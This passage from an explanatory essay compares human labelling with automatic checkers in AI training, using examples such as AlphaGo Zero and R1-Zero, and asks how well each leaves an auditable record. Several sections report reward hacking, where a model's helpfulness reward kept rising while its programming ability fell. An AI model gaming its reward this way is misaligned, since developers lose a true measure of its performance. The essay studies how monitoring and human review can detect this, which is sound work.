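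The difference in speed is harder to overcome. R1-Zero's training lasted 198 hours, so the checkers processed more than seven answers a second. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 44 years of full-time work. Automatic feedback also makes revisions quicker because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a developer who changes a principle doesn't have to collect new human labels. Some checkers are slow, however. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each solution took too long.

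Silver and colleagues argue that human data can limit how well a system performs. AlphaGo Zero's results support this for systems that imitate people. The limit matters less when people judge a task instead of demonstrating it, because they can often recognise a better performance than they could give, as most of the bowling agent's trainers did. But human judgement also becomes a limit when labellers can no longer tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one.

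Automatic signals have limits too. A unit test gives the same result for any two programs that pass it, even if one is much better. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, rewards for the outcome alone stopped being informative within a few steps. Self-play avoids this in Go because the opponent improves along with the learner.

For writing and other tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably, Guo and colleagues used examples that people helped create and kept reinforcement learning short. They used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training risked reward hacking. In one test, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

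### Is the record worse?

A system that learns without human labels can leave a detailed record. AlphaGo Zero's training program stored the board, the search results and the eventual winner for every position in the games it played against itself. Silver and colleagues used these games to trace when the program first played well-known corner sequences and when it began to prefer new ones. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

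R1-Zero's answers can also be used to trace how its behaviour changed during training. The model hardly ever wrote "wait" while reasoning at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider its work. But their training settings show that they doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and they attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. It could also have contributed to the increase in "wait", since longer answers give the model more room to reconsider. An investigator who had the answers but not the settings would miss this possibility.

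Storing so many attempts is practical. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, all 5.3 million would take up about 170 gigabytes. That is less than seven saved copies of a 13-billion-parameter model would need.

An investigator can also correct an automatic checker and run it again. Suppose the expenses firm had trained its program with accounting software that wrongly rejected receipts in foreign currencies. The auditor could fix the fault, rescore every stored decision and count the rewards that changed. With human labels, the firm would have to pay people to judge the claims again, and they might disagree with their own earlier verdicts. But even after rescoring, the auditor would have to retrain the program to find out how it would have behaved with the correct rewards.

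A check is easiest to repeat exactly when a simple program does it, though a test with a time limit may give a different result on a faster computer. If the checker is a language model, the developer has to keep the model, its instructions and its settings. For R1's helpfulness data, Guo and colleagues had a model judge each pair of answers four times, swapping their order at random, and averaged the verdicts. A record of only the average would not show any disagreement among the four verdicts.

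A checker's standard is also open to inspection. If the accounting software refuses anything over 500, the auditor can read the rule in the code, whereas L-07's strictness shows up only after someone has compared many labels. An automatic record can therefore show what a system was taught more clearly than a human one can, but it does not make causes much easier to find. In the BehaviorTrace experiment, attribution methods struggled even though the log recorded every bonus. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also points out that developers can rarely tell whether an individual rollout deserved its reward.

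The automatic record contains no sign that a person looked at a decision and found it reasonable. The refusal of the hotel bill for 560 might carry a reward of 1 because the software also refused it. The record would include no comment such as "Too expensive for two nights" and no disagreement from a second labeller. The auditor would know exactly which rule the software had followed, but not whether anyone at the firm thought it was a good rule for this case.

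People can also notice faults that the designers didn't anticipate. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages. The automatic checker looked only at the final answer and the format, but a person reading the early answers would probably have objected to the mixture, and the objection would have been in the record. No reward encouraged the mixing, so an investigator who searched the rewards for its cause would find nothing. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the base model, which had learned mainly from Chinese and English text. They later trained a smaller model with and without a reward for using one language. Its language became steadily more mixed without the reward and stayed consistent with it, though the model trained with the reward did slightly worse at programming.

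Coglianese and Crum argue that high-stakes systems, such as those that help doctors classify cancers, should rely more on human-guided training, partly because this would make them easier to explain. But they compare it with training that also uses human labels, so their argument doesn't settle whether training on images labelled by doctors makes a system easier to explain than training on a game or unit tests.

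### Keeping people for selected cases

Developers can combine different kinds of training signal. Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harm. R1's training combined program-checked answers, preference models and examples that people had edited or checked. Both systems worked well, which shows that such mixtures are practical. Neither project isolated what the human input contributed, because R1-Zero and R1 differ in too many ways, and Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness in all of their main versions.

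The evidence is better for having people check selected cases. When Min and colleagues had people review the 100 most suspicious comparisons in a public data set, they found 47 wrong labels, more than three times the 13 found in a random 100.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment suggests that expensive judges can also be used to monitor training. A cheap checker scored every answer during training, while the three stronger models examined only 300 questions per subject at regular intervals. These periodic checks were enough to show when the real improvement had stopped, although the training reward was still rising. A developer could have human experts do the same checks.

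The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the model see the rubric while it answered, then measured how likely it would be to give the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the answers' likelihood with and without the rubric narrowed as the model improved. In all four main training runs, this gap closely tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It reached its best value within 100 steps of their peak. A developer could use the gap to decide when to call in people, though the tests covered only two subjects and the judges were themselves models.

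The expenses firm could have software check receipts and limits, ask a language model for a second opinion, and send a claim to the finance department only when the two disagree. The record would then contain human reasons for the difficult claims. It should show what judged each of the others, so that nobody mistakes a program's verdict for a person's.

The software and the language model could still agree on a wrong decision, so the firm should have people check some of the routine claims as well. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision.
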